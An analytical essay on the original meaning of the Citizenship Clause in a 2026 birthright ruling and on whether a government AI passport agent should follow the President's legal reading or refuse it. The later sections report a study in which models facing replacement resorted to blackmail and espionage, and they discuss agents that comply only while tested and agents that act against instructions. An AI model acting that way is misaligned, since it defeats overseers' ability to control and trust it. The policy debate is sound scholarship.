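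He found some support in the Clause. The Amendment guarantees equal protection to anyone "within" a state's jurisdiction but grants citizenship to those "subject to" the jurisdiction of the United States, and lawyers usually presume that different words have different meanings. Justice Gray, however, had treated the two phrases as equivalent in *Wong Kim Ark*.

According to the majority's account of his dissent, Alito would ask whether another country automatically makes the child its national. Most countries in the 1860s treated the children of their citizens as nationals even when born during a temporary stay abroad, and most still do. Applied strictly, the test would therefore exclude from citizenship many children of lawful permanent residents, whose citizenship the order expressly left unchanged.

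It would also have excluded Wong Kim Ark, whose parents were Chinese subjects. Alito avoided this by making an exception for children whose parents had "done everything within their power" to become Americans. Roberts called the exception ad hoc, and this seems right. If the Clause requires that no foreign power have a claim on the child, it is unclear why the parents' efforts to become Americans should matter while that claim remains. The domicile theory does not need the exception, because Wong's parents were domiciled in California.

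### The objection to feudalism

Like Chief Justice Fuller in 1898, both dissents regarded the birthplace rule as a feudal relic unsuited to a republic. Alito traced the English subject's lifelong allegiance to the idea that God had appointed the king as a father to his people, an idea the Declaration of Independence rejected. Thomas described that allegiance as feudal bondage, citing *Citizenship Without Consent* (1985) by Peter Schuck and Rogers Smith. He pointed out that in 1868, the year the states ratified the Amendment, Congress passed a law supporting the right to give up one's citizenship.

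This objection confuses how a person acquires allegiance with whether the person can later give it up. Roberts noted that Americans before the Civil War argued fiercely about whether people could give up their allegiance but agreed that birth created it. Benjamin Keener and Keith Whittington made a similar point in *Contesting the Meaning of Citizenship*, published in The Regulatory Review after the ruling. They argued that Americans inherited the English rule and modified it so that citizens could lawfully renounce their citizenship. They thought the majority was right on originalist grounds and that the dissenters said much more about why the rule was un-American than about the evidence that Americans had kept it.

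The origins of the birthright citizenship rule are probably a poor guide to what it meant in 1868, because opponents of slavery had been using it for decades to argue that free Black Americans were citizens. William Yates, who published a treatise on their rights in 1838, called citizenship by birth "an ordinance of Heaven".

### "Not subject to any foreign power"

The wording of the 1866 Act is the revisionists' best textual evidence. On Thomas's reading, visitors remained subject to their home governments, while immigrants who had settled in the United States did not. Statements by Senator Lyman Trumbull, who sponsored the Act, strongly support this reading. Trumbull had considered a test of "owing allegiance" to the United States but abandoned it because temporary visitors owe a kind of allegiance too. He said that "we would have no right to make citizens" of "persons temporarily resident."

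Trumbull's remark is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for the domicile theory. He was explaining his choice of words for the provision on which Congress modeled the Clause, and he was talking about visitors. The Supreme Court majority did not quote the remark.

Roberts instead challenged the reading of the statute. Nations in this period generally claimed the right to regulate their citizens wherever they lived, so an immigrant who had settled in Ohio was still subject to a foreign power in that sense. If the statute excluded everyone over whom a foreign government claimed authority, it would exclude the children of nearly all immigrants. Thomas answered that the United States did not have to recognize such claims once a person had made a home in the country.

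Thomas's answer is reasonable, but it weakens the appeal to plain language. If the phrase covers only foreign claims that the United States recognized, readers can't tell from the words alone which claims those were. He needs separate evidence that Americans recognized a foreign government's power over a visitor's child born on American soil. Trumbull's remark provides some, but the text of the Act does not.

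Congress also dropped the phrase when it wrote the Amendment. Roberts quoted Trumbull as saying that the new wording was better, and Gray had written in *Wong Kim Ark* that the change removed "any possible doubt". Thomas explained the change more narrowly. Senators worried that "Indians not taxed" might exclude people who had left their tribes but were too poor to pay tax, and that states might manipulate their taxes to control who became a citizen. On this account, Congress replaced the wording to fix a problem with how it treated tribal members and left the rule for foreigners unchanged.

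The later history of the statute favors Thomas here. Congress re-enacted the old phrase in 1870 and kept it until 1940. If the Clause covered visitors' children and the statute did not, then Congress contradicted the Amendment two years after its ratification, and nobody seems to have objected. The majority did not explain the re-enactment. Congress may never have understood the old phrase to exclude these children, but that is hard to reconcile with what Trumbull said about temporary residents.

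### What members of Congress said

In the most famous sentence of the debates, Senator Jacob Howard, who introduced the Clause, said it would exclude people born in the country who are "foreigners, aliens, who belong to the families of embassadors or foreign ministers". Thomas read this as confirmation that the children of visitors were not citizens, while Roberts called the sentence ambiguous.

Howard's wording is grammatically ambiguous, but neither reading gives domicile any role. He may have been listing several excluded groups, or he may have been describing one group, the families of diplomats, in several words. A list would exclude more people than the domicile theory does, because an immigrant with a permanent home in Ohio is also an alien. That reading suits Alito better. If Howard was describing one group, he was just restating the usual exception for diplomats.

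Howard also said that the Clause required "full and complete" jurisdiction, the same as the United States had over its citizens. Trumbull said that being subject to U.S. jurisdiction meant not owing allegiance to anybody else. Both dissenters can use these statements, but the senators were discussing the tribes, and Howard's example of someone outside this complete jurisdiction was a member of a tribe. An agent that searched the debates for the word "complete" would find the quotations but could miss the context.

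Representative James Wilson, speaking in the House in support of the 1866 Act, said that every person born in the United States was a natural-born citizen, except, "it may be", the children of "temporary sojourners" or of foreign governments' representatives. Roberts stressed the words "it may be", but they prove little because Wilson also applied them to the children of foreign representatives, whose exclusion was well established. The remark shows that at least one supporter of the Act thought it might not cover visitors' children.

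Senator William Fessenden made a similar remark to Wilson's shortly before Howard introduced the Clause, giving the example of a child born to parents who were "from abroad temporarily in this country" as someone who might not be a citizen. Roberts countered that statements embracing the common-law rule were more frequent and more explicit, and he cited seven members of Congress. By his count, speakers used the word "domicile" twice in discussing the relevant part of the Act and in only one speech on the Clause. That count somewhat understates Thomas's case, because "temporarily resident" expresses the same idea without the word. Still, if Congress had wanted citizenship to depend on each family's domicile, it is surprising that nobody discussed how officials would determine it.

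The exchanges about Chinese and Romani children are the strongest evidence on the other side. Opponents of the Act objected that it would make these children citizens. Trumbull agreed that it would, answering "Undoubtedly" when asked about Romani children in particular. President Andrew Johnson made the same objection when he vetoed the bill, but Congress overrode him. When Senator Edgar Cowan raised the objection again during the debate on the Clause, Senator John Conness of California answered that the children of Chinese parents there should be citizens.

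These exchanges are very hard to reconcile with the sole allegiance theory, because the Chinese parents remained subjects of the Emperor and Trumbull said nothing about their having to sever that tie. The domicile theory is mostly consistent with them. Thomas argued that foreigners' children were generally citizens because their parents had generally settled in the country, and many Chinese immigrants had.

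The Romani are harder for him to explain. Cowan described them as people who wandered from place to place, so his colleagues would not have been picturing families with fixed homes. Under the law of domicile, a person keeps their last domicile until they settle somewhere new, and for some Romani parents that last domicile would have been abroad. Trumbull made no exception for them in his answer. The legal scholar Gerard Magliocca pointed out, in a brief that both Roberts and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited, that English law had made no such exception either.

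### Practice and treatises after ratification

Thomas's longest list of evidence comes from after 1868. Yale professor William Robinson wrote in 1875 that a foreigner's child born in the United States was a citizen only if the parents were permanently domiciled there. Francis Wharton, Alexander Morse, Justice Samuel Miller and Henry Campbell Black, who compiled *Black's Law Dictionary*, said much the same over the next two decades. The State Department refused to recognize as citizens several people born in the United States to Swiss, Saxon, German and Austrian parents. In 1890 a Treasury lawyer decided that a baby born in New York to an Irish immigrant, Mary Deveraux, was not a citizen because officials had let the mother off her ship only to give birth and had not yet admitted her.

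The majority regarded most of this as an attempt to change the law. In 1871, Secretary of State Hamilton Fish wrote that birthplace determined citizenship "irrespective of parentage". Roberts dated the turn away from this view to the 1880s, when Congress passed the first Chinese Exclusion Act and Grover Cleveland became president. He noted that the new treatises relied on international law and admitted both that the common law was against them and that the Clause's language was very broad.

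Some of these writers also had ugly motives. Wharton argued that Chinese people as a group could not be domiciled in the United States. Jackson quoted an earlier passage in which Wharton warned that admitting them to such rights would establish "a foreign barbarism" in the country.

Thomas reasonably answered that the people the State Department turned away were mostly European, and that a domicile test was poorly suited to excluding the Chinese, many of whom had settled permanently. Some of his evidence also predates the 1880s. California's code of 1872 left the "children of transient aliens" out of its definition of state citizens, and in 1878 the State Department rejected the claim of Joseph Speck, who was born in the United States to Swiss parents. Thomas attributed the January 1885 refusal of Ludwig Hausding's claim to Cleveland's administration, but it came two months before Cleveland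 took office.

The early evidence is more mixed than either side suggested. Both sides cite Attorney General George Williams. In 1872 he wrote that Francois Heinrich, born in New York to Austrian parents, was originally an American, and in 1873 he wrote that "jurisdiction" in the Clause meant absolute or complete jurisdiction. Fish agreed with the 1872 opinion but treated Heinrich as an Austrian because he lived in Austria. Thomas counted this as a denial of citizenship. But for a passport agent, the important words are "originally clothed with American nationality", because the Texas girl's claim depends on her status at birth.

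The same distinction weakens other examples. Speck's father had taken him back to Switzerland, and the State Department reasoned in 1878 that a boy's status follows his father's until he comes of age. In 1883 the department wrote that a child "taken by his father abroad" acquires the father's nationality. These decisions could mean that the children lost their citizenship by leaving, or that they had to return to claim it, and don't clearly mean that they were never citizens. The unambiguous statement came in November 1885, when Secretary of State Thomas Bayard wrote that Richard Greisser, born in Ohio to a father domiciled in Germany, was subject to a foreign power "on his birth".

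Thomas's evidence from before ratification is sparser but may be more valuable. He cited two Civil War documents, a provost judge's letter of 1863 and a general's note of 1865, in which officials considered whether the American-born children of foreigners could avoid the draft. The officials treated these children as citizens if the family had settled permanently. Thomas relied on the legal scholar Ilan Wurman's article *Jurisdiction and Citizenship* (2026), which discusses the draft records. Two wartime documents can't establish a national rule, but they weren't written to keep out Chinese immigrants.

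A similar dispute concerns Attorney General Bates's opinion of 1862. Bates wrote that a person born in the country is "prima facie" a citizen, meaning a citizen unless something shows otherwise. Kurt Lash, another scholar on whom Thomas relied, used the phrase in the title of his article *Prima Facie Citizenship* (2026). Thomas connected the phrase to a rule that birthplace was only prima facie evidence of domicile, so that proof of a foreign home would defeat the claim to citizenship. But Bates wrote that the exceptions were few and consisted of the children of foreign ministers "and the like", a description that does not readily fit the children of foreign students.

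### The purpose of the Amendment

Everyone in *Barbara* agreed that the Amendment's central purpose was to give citizenship to the people *Dred Scott* had excluded from it. Thomas argued that this purpose limits whom the Clause covers. He said Black Americans were entitled to citizenship because they were already Americans, with no other homeland and no allegiance to any foreign power. He quoted the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had demanded citizenship for Black people "not as aliens nor as exiles" but as Americans. On this view, the Clause's authors never intended their promise to freed slaves to extend to the children of visitors.

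Jackson answered him in a concurrence, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the relevant part. Jackson accepted the central purpose but argued that the people who fought for the Amendment pursued it through a universal rule. In the decades before ratification, Black Americans held more than 600 local and national conventions. Delegates often argued that they were citizens because they had been born in the country, and they did not ask for a rule that applied only to them.

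Jackson's best evidence is a change in the citizenship provision of the 1866 Act. Trumbull's first draft covered "all persons of African descent born in the United States". The next day he withdrew it and proposed one that covered all persons born in the country and not subject to any foreign power, "without any distinction of color". Jackson conceded that Thomas's view might have been well founded if the first draft had become law.

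This answers the claim that the Clause was only for freed slaves and people in similar positions. It is a less complete answer to the domicile theory, which also applies to people of every race. The first half of Trumbull's second draft was universal, but the draft still contained the words about foreign powers that the justices were arguing over. Jackson also needed the rest of the majority's history to show that visitors' children are citizens.

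Overall, the evidence favors the majority, but less strongly than its opinion implies. The revisionists' case is strongest on temporary visitors, where Trumbull's remark, the draft records and some early treatises support it. It is weaker on parents who have settled unlawfully, because almost nobody in 1866 had reason to discuss unlawful presence. Immigration was unrestricted before the Civil War, as Alito himself noted.

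### A child of parents who settled unlawfully

Suppose a boy is born in Ohio in May 2025 to parents who entered the country unlawfully ten years earlier. They have worked in the same town ever since and intend to stay permanently. Neither has legal status.

The order excludes him because his mother is unlawfully present and his father is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The length of their stay makes no difference.

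The domicile theory may well make him a citizen, because his parents live in Ohio and mean to remain, which satisfies the ordinary definition of domicile. Gorsuch wrote that what matters is whether the parents "have made this place their home" (Coyle, 2026, *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement*). He recognized that parents like these may have done so. Thomas left open whether people present unlawfully can ever acquire a domicile. He listed reasons to think they can't: their presence violates federal law, the government can remove them at any time, and some courts have held that they lack the legal capacity. But he acknowledged that many others thought long-term residents could meet the test.

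The government could defend the whole order only on the stricter view that domicile requires legal permission. But that view costs the theory some of its original appeal, because Thomas had presented domicile as a matter of where people build their lives. A family that has spent ten years in an Ohio town has built its life there by any ordinary standard.

Under the sole-allegiance theory, the agent would have to look up the nationality law of the parents' home country. The boy is not an American citizen under the Clause if that country automatically makes him its national, but he may be one if it requires his parents to register him first. The Regulatory Review essay notes that many children could be citizens under Alito's theory for this reason. The agent could therefore give different answers for two boys born in the same hospital whose parents have identical immigration histories but come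 from different countries. It is also unclear whether parents with no lawful way to apply for citizenship could qualify for Alito's exception by doing everything within their power.

The table compares the boy with two other children, on the assumption that both parents come from a country that automatically gives their child its nationality.

| Parents' situation | The order | Domicile theory | Sole-allegiance theory | *Barbara* majority |
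|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a two-week tourist visit | Not a citizen | Not a citizen | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| Settled unlawfully for ten years | Not a citizen | Possibly a citizen | Not a citizen, unless Alito's exception applies | Citizen |
| Lawful permanent residents | Citizen | Citizen | Not a citizen, unless Alito's exception applies | Citizen |

Under the domicile theory, the order is right about the tourists and the permanent residents but may be wrong about the boy. Under the sole-allegiance theory, it is right about the tourists but may be too generous to the permanent residents' child. An agent would have needed a further theory to explain these differences before applying the order on the ground that it stated the Clause's original meaning.

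### What "be an originalist" leaves open

The justices disagreed about which sources show original meaning, and an agency would have to decide which ones its agent should use. An agent limited to the text, contemporary dictionaries and the common law would very likely issue the Texas girl's passport. Her claim would be less certain if the agent could also treat the 1866 Act as a guide to the Clause. The agency would also need to decide whether a senator's explanation in debate counts as evidence of what the public understood, because Trumbull's remarks support both sides.

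The agent would have to decide how much weight to give later practice. An instruction to consult early practice isn't precise enough. With a cutoff in 1872, the agent would find Fish's statement that parentage is irrelevant and Williams's first opinion, both of which favor the girl. With a cutoff in 1890, it would also find Bayard's decision and several treatises against her. It would also need a way to discount some sources, since a treatise written to reform the law is poor evidence of what the law was.

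A third instruction would cover how to generalize from exceptions. Everyone agreed that the Clause excludes the children of diplomats and of tribal members. Roberts inferred that it excludes people over whom the United States has given up authority out of respect for another sovereign. Thomas inferred that it excludes people whose home is elsewhere, and Alito that it excludes people with a foreign allegiance. The same two exceptions fit all three principles, so the agent could not choose among the principles by studying the exceptions.

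Finally, the agency would have to assign the burden of proof, and the history of the 1860s can't settle where it belongs. Roberts put the burden on those who claimed that Americans had departed from the English rule, and found their evidence scant. Alito wrote that the country "had better be certain" the Constitution requires a medieval rule before accepting it. When the record is this mixed, the burden could decide an application. An agent that presumes the birthplace rule survived until someone proves otherwise would issue the Texas girl's passport, while one that demands certainty before recognizing her citizenship might refuse it on the same evidence.

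## Whether a government AI should follow the President's reading or refuse it

Even after an agency settles how its agent should interpret the law, it has to decide whether the agent's conclusion should count for anything when the President disagrees. For example, the agent might read the Clause and the precedents and conclude that the Texas girl is a citizen, but the President has announced the opposite conclusion and told the State Department to act on it.

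One position is that the agent should apply the executive branch's official reading until a court forbids it, even if its own analysis disagrees. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues instead that a government AI agent should refuse an illegal order no matter who gives it.

### The case for the official reading

One argument for following the President's reading is that voters elected him, not the software that checks passport applications. Executive Order 14215, signed by Trump on February 18, 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), opens with a version of this argument. On its account, the Constitution gives the executive power to one elected person, who can't do all the work alone and so relies on subordinates. They remain under the President's control, and the President answers to the voters. If a passport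 office could apply its own view of the Constitution, voters who disliked the results couldn't vote out the people responsible.

The birthright order fits this argument in one respect, because Trump signed it publicly on the first day of his term and everyone knew who was responsible. But Justice Gray wrote in *Wong Kim Ark* that the Citizenship Clause put the birthplace rule beyond Congress's power, and an election can't settle a question that the Constitution has taken away from elected officials. A defender of the President could answer that someone has to decide whether the Constitution did take this question away, and that the first decision should fall to a person voters can punish for getting it wrong.

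Uniformity is another reason to defer. If each clerk applied a personal reading, the girl's passport would depend on who opened her file. A single AI agent mostly solves that problem without the President's help, because copies of one model with the same instructions should treat similar files alike. But the State Department might still recognize the girl as a citizen while the Social Security Administration, using another company's model, refused her a number. An official reading would prevent that, though it adds less uniformity than it would among human clerks who each interpreted the Fourteenth Amendment for themselves.

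Deference is also how the executive branch normally works. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the President can interpret the law in ways that bind the whole branch. Presidents usually delegate this power to the Attorney General, who delegates it to the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office that advises the rest of the government. An agent that followed the official reading would be doing what the Justice Department expects of its lawyers.

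The agent may also be wrong about the law. How reliably AI models interpret constitutions is an empirical question, but the risk would remain even if they did it well. Four justices declined to join the constitutional holding in *Barbara*, so an agent that reasoned as well as a Supreme Court justice might still have reached either answer. Legal skill alone therefore doesn't justify an agent in acting on its own conclusion against the President's.

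The last argument is about who makes the agent, since the State Department would probably buy its model from a private company. If the company had trained the model to refuse orders that the company considered unconstitutional, the company's view of the Citizenship Clause could decide who got a passport. Voters did not elect the company's executives, and the Senate did not confirm them. The executives might never have thought about the Clause, since the model's reading of it could be a side effect of training for something else.

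This objection is awkward for supporters of law-following AI, because they make a similar one against developers. They prefer to align AI systems with law partly because developers have no democratic mandate to impose their own values. Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds this argument persuasive in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, though the paper is mostly critical of the proposal. But when lawyers disagree about what the law means, somebody still has to choose a reading for the model. If the developer chooses, much of the democratic advantage disappears.

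A defender of the official reading claims only that the agent should defer when the President has a reading that serious lawyers are willing to argue in court. The defender could agree that the agent should obey injunctions and refuse orders that no lawyer could defend, such as an instruction to sell passports.

### Whether Executive Order 14215 would bind software

Section 7 of Executive Order 14215 makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". It also forbids employees to advance a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States, in regulations, guidance or litigation, without the President's authorization or the Attorney General's written authorization. Trump signed the order two days before the first births covered by the birthright order. A human passport officer would therefore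 have had one instruction not to issue the girl's passport and another not to act on a different view of the law.

Read literally, section 7 does not apply to an AI agent. It takes its definition of "employees" from 5 U.S.C. § 2105, which covers officers and individuals whom the government appoints to the civil service. Software is not an individual, and nobody appoints it. The birthright order mentions "officers, employees, or agents", but "agents" there almost certainly has its older legal meaning of people who act on a department's behalf.

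The gap makes little practical difference, because section 7 binds the employees who would write the agent's instructions, approve its use and answer for its output. An official who told the agent to approve files like the girl's would depart from the President's reading in the course of official duties. The birthright order also barred the department itself from issuing the passport, whether a person or a program prepared it.

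The case is harder if the model acquired its reading in training and no employee chose it. Nobody in the department would have advanced a contrary interpretation, at least until someone noticed what the agent was doing. Leaving the reading in place after that would look a lot like choosing it.

Executive Order 14215 has the same escape clause as the birthright order, requiring agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". A judge would read "applicable law" to include the Constitution, but an employee would find the clause much harder to rely on because section 7 lets the President decide what the law is within the executive branch.

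The order has no expiry date. The Democratic National Committee brought the first lawsuit against it, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' commentary *DNC Files First Challenge to Executive Order Seizing Power*. Much of the order concerns independent agencies, which Congress had partly shielded from the President. The Supreme Court has since dismantled the rules that protected those agencies' heads from dismissal without cause, with a narrow exception for the Federal Reserve, as Washburn Law's *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (2026) explains. The State Department never had that protection, so the President already had strong control over passport policy.

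### The case for an agent that refuses

O'Keefe and colleagues start from the relationship between an agent and its principal, the person it works for. A loyal agent acts for the principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. A law-following AI is loyal only within the law. It refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which treats the law as a set of risks to its principal. A henchman would avoid a crime that investigators were likely to discover, because discovery would hurt its principal, but would commit the same crime if it expected nobody to find out.

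Under the proposal, AI agents would read laws in ordinary language, as current models can already do, so programmers wouldn't need to translate statutes into code. The proposal doesn't require perfect obedience to every law. Its priorities are constitutional law, criminal law and the basic rules on injuring other people, and it leaves open the possibility of letting an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal.

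The case for law-following AI is strongest in government because the usual ways of punishing illegal conduct work badly there. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, and when a victim does win damages, they are usually paid with public money. A president can also pardon subordinates who commit federal crimes. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists these weaknesses and adds that the threat of punishment still restrains human officials to some degree. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that an AI agent has no innate fear of punishment. Replacing officials with agents would therefore remove even that restraint.

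O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prison. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. He says something disrespectful to a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. His lawyer can't call back until the next day, which is too late. He can at least sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the same note, he could not sue the agent, because the statute allows suits only against a "person". He would also have no claim against the medical staff, whom the agent had deceived, or against the state, which is immune from suit in this example.

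The example depends on a state with unusually strong immunity, and Congress or a state legislature could remedy that by letting people sue the government directly. The paper suggests that Congress do this for federal agencies. But a right to sue afterward would not save the prisoner's sight. Some injuries happen faster than a court can act, which is a real difficulty for the view that an agent should carry out any official instruction until a court intervenes.

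O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also worry about seizures of power. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. They cite a hypothetical from Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse that order, but a team of AI henchmen might carry it out.

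The birthright order is very different from these examples. Trump published it, government lawyers defended it, and judges reviewed it within weeks. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan are firmest about AI agents that exercise the government's most coercive domestic powers, which they list as surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and incarceration. Passport work is not on that list, but the longer article counts deciding who is eligible for government benefits among the powers an agent could abuse, and citizenship affects far more of a child's life than any single benefit. The argument therefore seems to apply to a passport agent, though less urgently than to an agent with those coercive powers.

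O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to impose the requirement. The government will need money to use AI agents on a large scale, and Congress could provide it on the condition that the agents pass a specified test of law-following before they start work. This partly answers the worry about private companies, because elected legislators would set the standard.

A president might object that such a condition interferes with the power to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments against that objection but don't give them, and they acknowledge that the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power. The strongest argument is probably that the President has no right to have the law broken. Even the *CASA* majority accepted that the executive has a duty to follow the law, though it limited the courts' power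 to enforce that duty.

### What a law-following agent does when the law is disputed

Refusal is easiest to defend when an order is obviously illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two approaches to disputed law but leave the question open.

The agent could rely on its own judgment of the legal materials. The paper warns that such an agent might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and disturb the legal system by acting on them. This concern is close to the reliability argument for deferring to the President.

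Or the agent could predict what a court would decide. They find this more appealing because it ties the agent to an existing human authority. They would restrict what goes into the prediction. An agent should not treat an action as lawful because it expects to hide the evidence, bribe a judge or talk the President into a pardon. Federal judges already make similar predictions, called "Erie guesses", about how a state's highest court would rule when they have to apply state law that the state's own courts have not settled.

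Predicting how a court would rule also has limits. Many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a judge, so there is no ruling to predict. The birthright order avoided that problem because lawsuits began almost at once. The more serious difficulty was choosing which court to predict. The first judge to hear a case and the Supreme Court a year later might well disagree, and the paper refers only to an "appropriate" court.

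They also want a way to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow the law or is rationalizing. The birthright dispute suggests how difficult this would be. A capable model could have written a respectable brief for either side in 2025, so writing one would have been poor evidence of good faith. A better test might be whether the agent reached the same conclusion when its principal wanted the opposite one.

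Telling the agent to avoid legal risk would not help with the Texas file, because approving the application and denying it both carried some. If the girl was a citizen, denying her a passport on the ground that she wasn't one would violate her rights. But another statute, 22 U.S.C. § 212, reserves passports for people who owe allegiance to the United States, and the order's defenders argued that children like her did not owe the necessary kind of allegiance. If they were right, issuing her a passport would be illegal.

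The agent would also have rules from its developer. According to O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, leading AI companies have begun instructing their systems to obey the law even when users tell them not to. That instruction does little to resolve this dispute, because the President's lawyers and the families' lawyers both believed they were obeying the law.

Broader guidance about judgment could matter more than it seems to. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its model Claude. The constitutional scholar Michael Dorf discussed it in *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude*, on the blog Dorf on Law. He noted that it contains some strict rules, such as a ban on helping anyone who seeks weapons capable of mass casualties. But he was more struck by Anthropic's statement, in an accompanying blog post, that models need "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically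 following specific rules".

Dorf observed that replacing "models" with "Justices of the Supreme Court" would produce an argument against originalism. If Dorf is right, a developer could tilt a model toward one side of a constitutional debate without mentioning the Constitution. But a blog post can't establish whether this kind of training changes how a model reads the Fourteenth Amendment.

### Objections to law-following AI

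In August 2025 the Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe is director of research, brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge to discuss the proposal. Several of their criticisms are directly relevant to the passport agent.

One point raised in the discussions was that a law-following AI needs a theory of interpretation. The Lawfare report of the discussions asks whether the AI should be a textualist, which follows the ordinary meaning of the words, or a purposivist, which looks to what the lawmakers were trying to achieve. The report recommends that designers make such choices explicitly. This is sensible, but it leaves open which choice to make and who should make it.

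Participants also raised the problem of perfect enforcement as a reason to be careful about AI agents that follow the law too strictly. Human officials overlook minor violations and make exceptions, and people often resent automatic enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. For the birthright order, this is at least as strong an objection to agents that follow the President. Busy human staff would probably have missed some of the children the order covered, while an agent checking every parent's immigration record would have missed far fewer.

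Others objected that giving AI agents legal duties would take attention away from the people who build and use them. O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that developers and users are creating and directing a new kind of actor, that the law should describe this accurately, and that developers and users should have a duty to make sure their agents follow the law. This reply works only if someone enforces that duty. Otherwise, an official could defend wrongly denying someone a document by saying that the agent had raised no objection.

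Other participants wanted to replace the model of one agent with one principal. A passport agent arguably has obligations to the department, the applicant and the public. On this view it should act as a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to look after the interests of others, and balance its duties to all three. This is attractive because it treats the girl as someone the agent serves. But it would give the agent more discretion than a rule against illegal acts does, and the agent's discretion is what defenders of the official reading worry about.

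Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent that follows the letter of the law may satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. For example, an agent forbidden to deny passports to citizens could keep asking the girl's parents for one more document and never deny anything. An agent that follows the spirit of the law has to work out what the law is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this requires the moral and social judgments that supporters of law-following AI had hoped to avoid.

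Justices Thomas and Jackson, for example, disagreed over the purpose of the Fourteenth Amendment. Supporters can reply that law, unlike morality, has courts that eventually settle such disagreements. That is an advantage, though the courts took seventeen months to settle this one.

Hernandez Delgado's main objection is that developers do not know how to make an AI reliably follow any constraint, and nobody has shown that legal constraints are easier to instill than others. The worry is "performative compliance", in which an agent follows the law while it appears to be under test and stops when oversight weakens. In 2025, Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies where they faced a conflict with their operator or a threat of replacement. Every major model did something harmful, such as blackmail or corporate espionage, in at least some runs. Explicit instructions not to do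 so reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

O'Keefe and colleagues largely agree about the state of the technology. They argue that AI agents will not follow the law by default and that current training methods offer no strong guarantee that they will. The objection is therefore a strong argument against trusting an agent because it passed one legal exam. But it doesn't favor the President's reading, because an agent told to apply that reading could also comply during tests and do something else afterward. Hernandez Delgado recommends repeated testing and continued monitoring, which an agency would need under either position.

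### The clerk who refuses and the agent that refuses

A human passport officer who thought the order was unconstitutional could have objected to a supervisor, asked for different work, reported the problem as a whistleblower or resigned.

The officer could also refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues write that civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, but that its exact extent is unclear. Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* says that federal law protects public servants who refuse such orders, but that most don't know the protection exists or how to use it.

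Even an officer who knew about the protection would have taken a risk by refusing. It covers the refusal of an illegal order, and in April 2025 the Supreme Court was still more than a year from deciding whether this one was illegal. The risk has since grown for some federal employees because Trump has signed an order removing job protections from certain staff, as reported in Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections*.

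If the officer refuses anyway, the supervisor will probably hand the file to a colleague, and the girl will be no closer to a passport. One refusal rarely stops a policy, but other people learn from it that someone with inside knowledge thinks the policy is illegal and is willing to risk a career over it. If hundreds of officers refuse, the policy may collapse. So the influence of human refusal depends on how many people object and how much they are prepared to lose.

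An AI agent has no comparable middle ground. If one model handled every application, refusing would halt the policy in every office on the same day, and obeying would mean that nobody handling the files had objected. O'Keefe and colleagues value a diverse and imperfectly loyal government workforce because it makes abuse harder to organize. A single model lacks that diversity, and it would also be loyal if it worked as intended.

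An agent also has no salary or career to lose by refusing, so we can't infer anything about the strength of its convictions from a refusal, the way we can from an official's resignation. The department could replace the model with a more compliant one, leaving no former employee to testify about what happened.

O'Keefe and colleagues recognize a related problem with their own proposal. If every law-following agent took instructions on the law from the courts, a single district judge might be able to change how all of them behave. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law that governs these agents to panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Following the official reading raises the same concern, because one signature changes the result in every file. A developer's next training run might also change every result.

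An agency could avoid the problem by not using AI agents for such work. O'Keefe and colleagues are skeptical of broad bans because capable agents could improve public services and because foreign governments may adopt them anyway. Neither reason is very strong for passports, where the government could automate routine files and leave disputed ones to people. An agent would come closest to acting like the officer who objects if it recorded its objection and passed the file to a human, who must then take responsibility for the decision.

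### The Texas girl under each position

Judges had blocked the order before the girl was born, so an agent that followed the official reading "until a court forbids it" might have had to issue her passport. This comparison of the two positions therefore assumes that no judge had yet ruled.

The agent that follows the official reading applies the order and refuses. Its own view of *Wong Kim Ark* makes no difference.

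The law-following agent must first decide what the law is. If it takes *Wong Kim Ark* to cover the children of visitors, it concludes that the girl is a citizen and that the order is illegal. It is still unclear what the agent should refuse to do. In the main examples of law-following AI, refusal prevents the harm. The rival survives if SEAL Team Six refuses to act. But if a passport agent only declines to sign a denial, the girl still has no passport, which is what the President wanted. To help her, the agent would have to issue the passport against a direct instruction. That is a much bigger step than refusing to take part, and an argument for conscientious refusal does not automatically justify it.

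Defenders of the official reading can agree with their opponents that an order can be illegal before a court says so. When the *Barbara* majority held that these children are citizens under the Constitution, it was interpreting a text from 1868. The girl was therefore a citizen from the day she was born, and withholding her passport on the ground that she wasn't would have been illegal at the time, even if no judge had yet ruled on the question.

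They disagree about who may act on a judgment of illegality before the courts have finished. Defenders of the official reading would leave that to the President, whom judges could correct. Their opponents reply that the President would then decide the limits of presidential power in every case until somebody won a lawsuit. Families who could not find a lawyer, or did not know they needed one, might never get to court.

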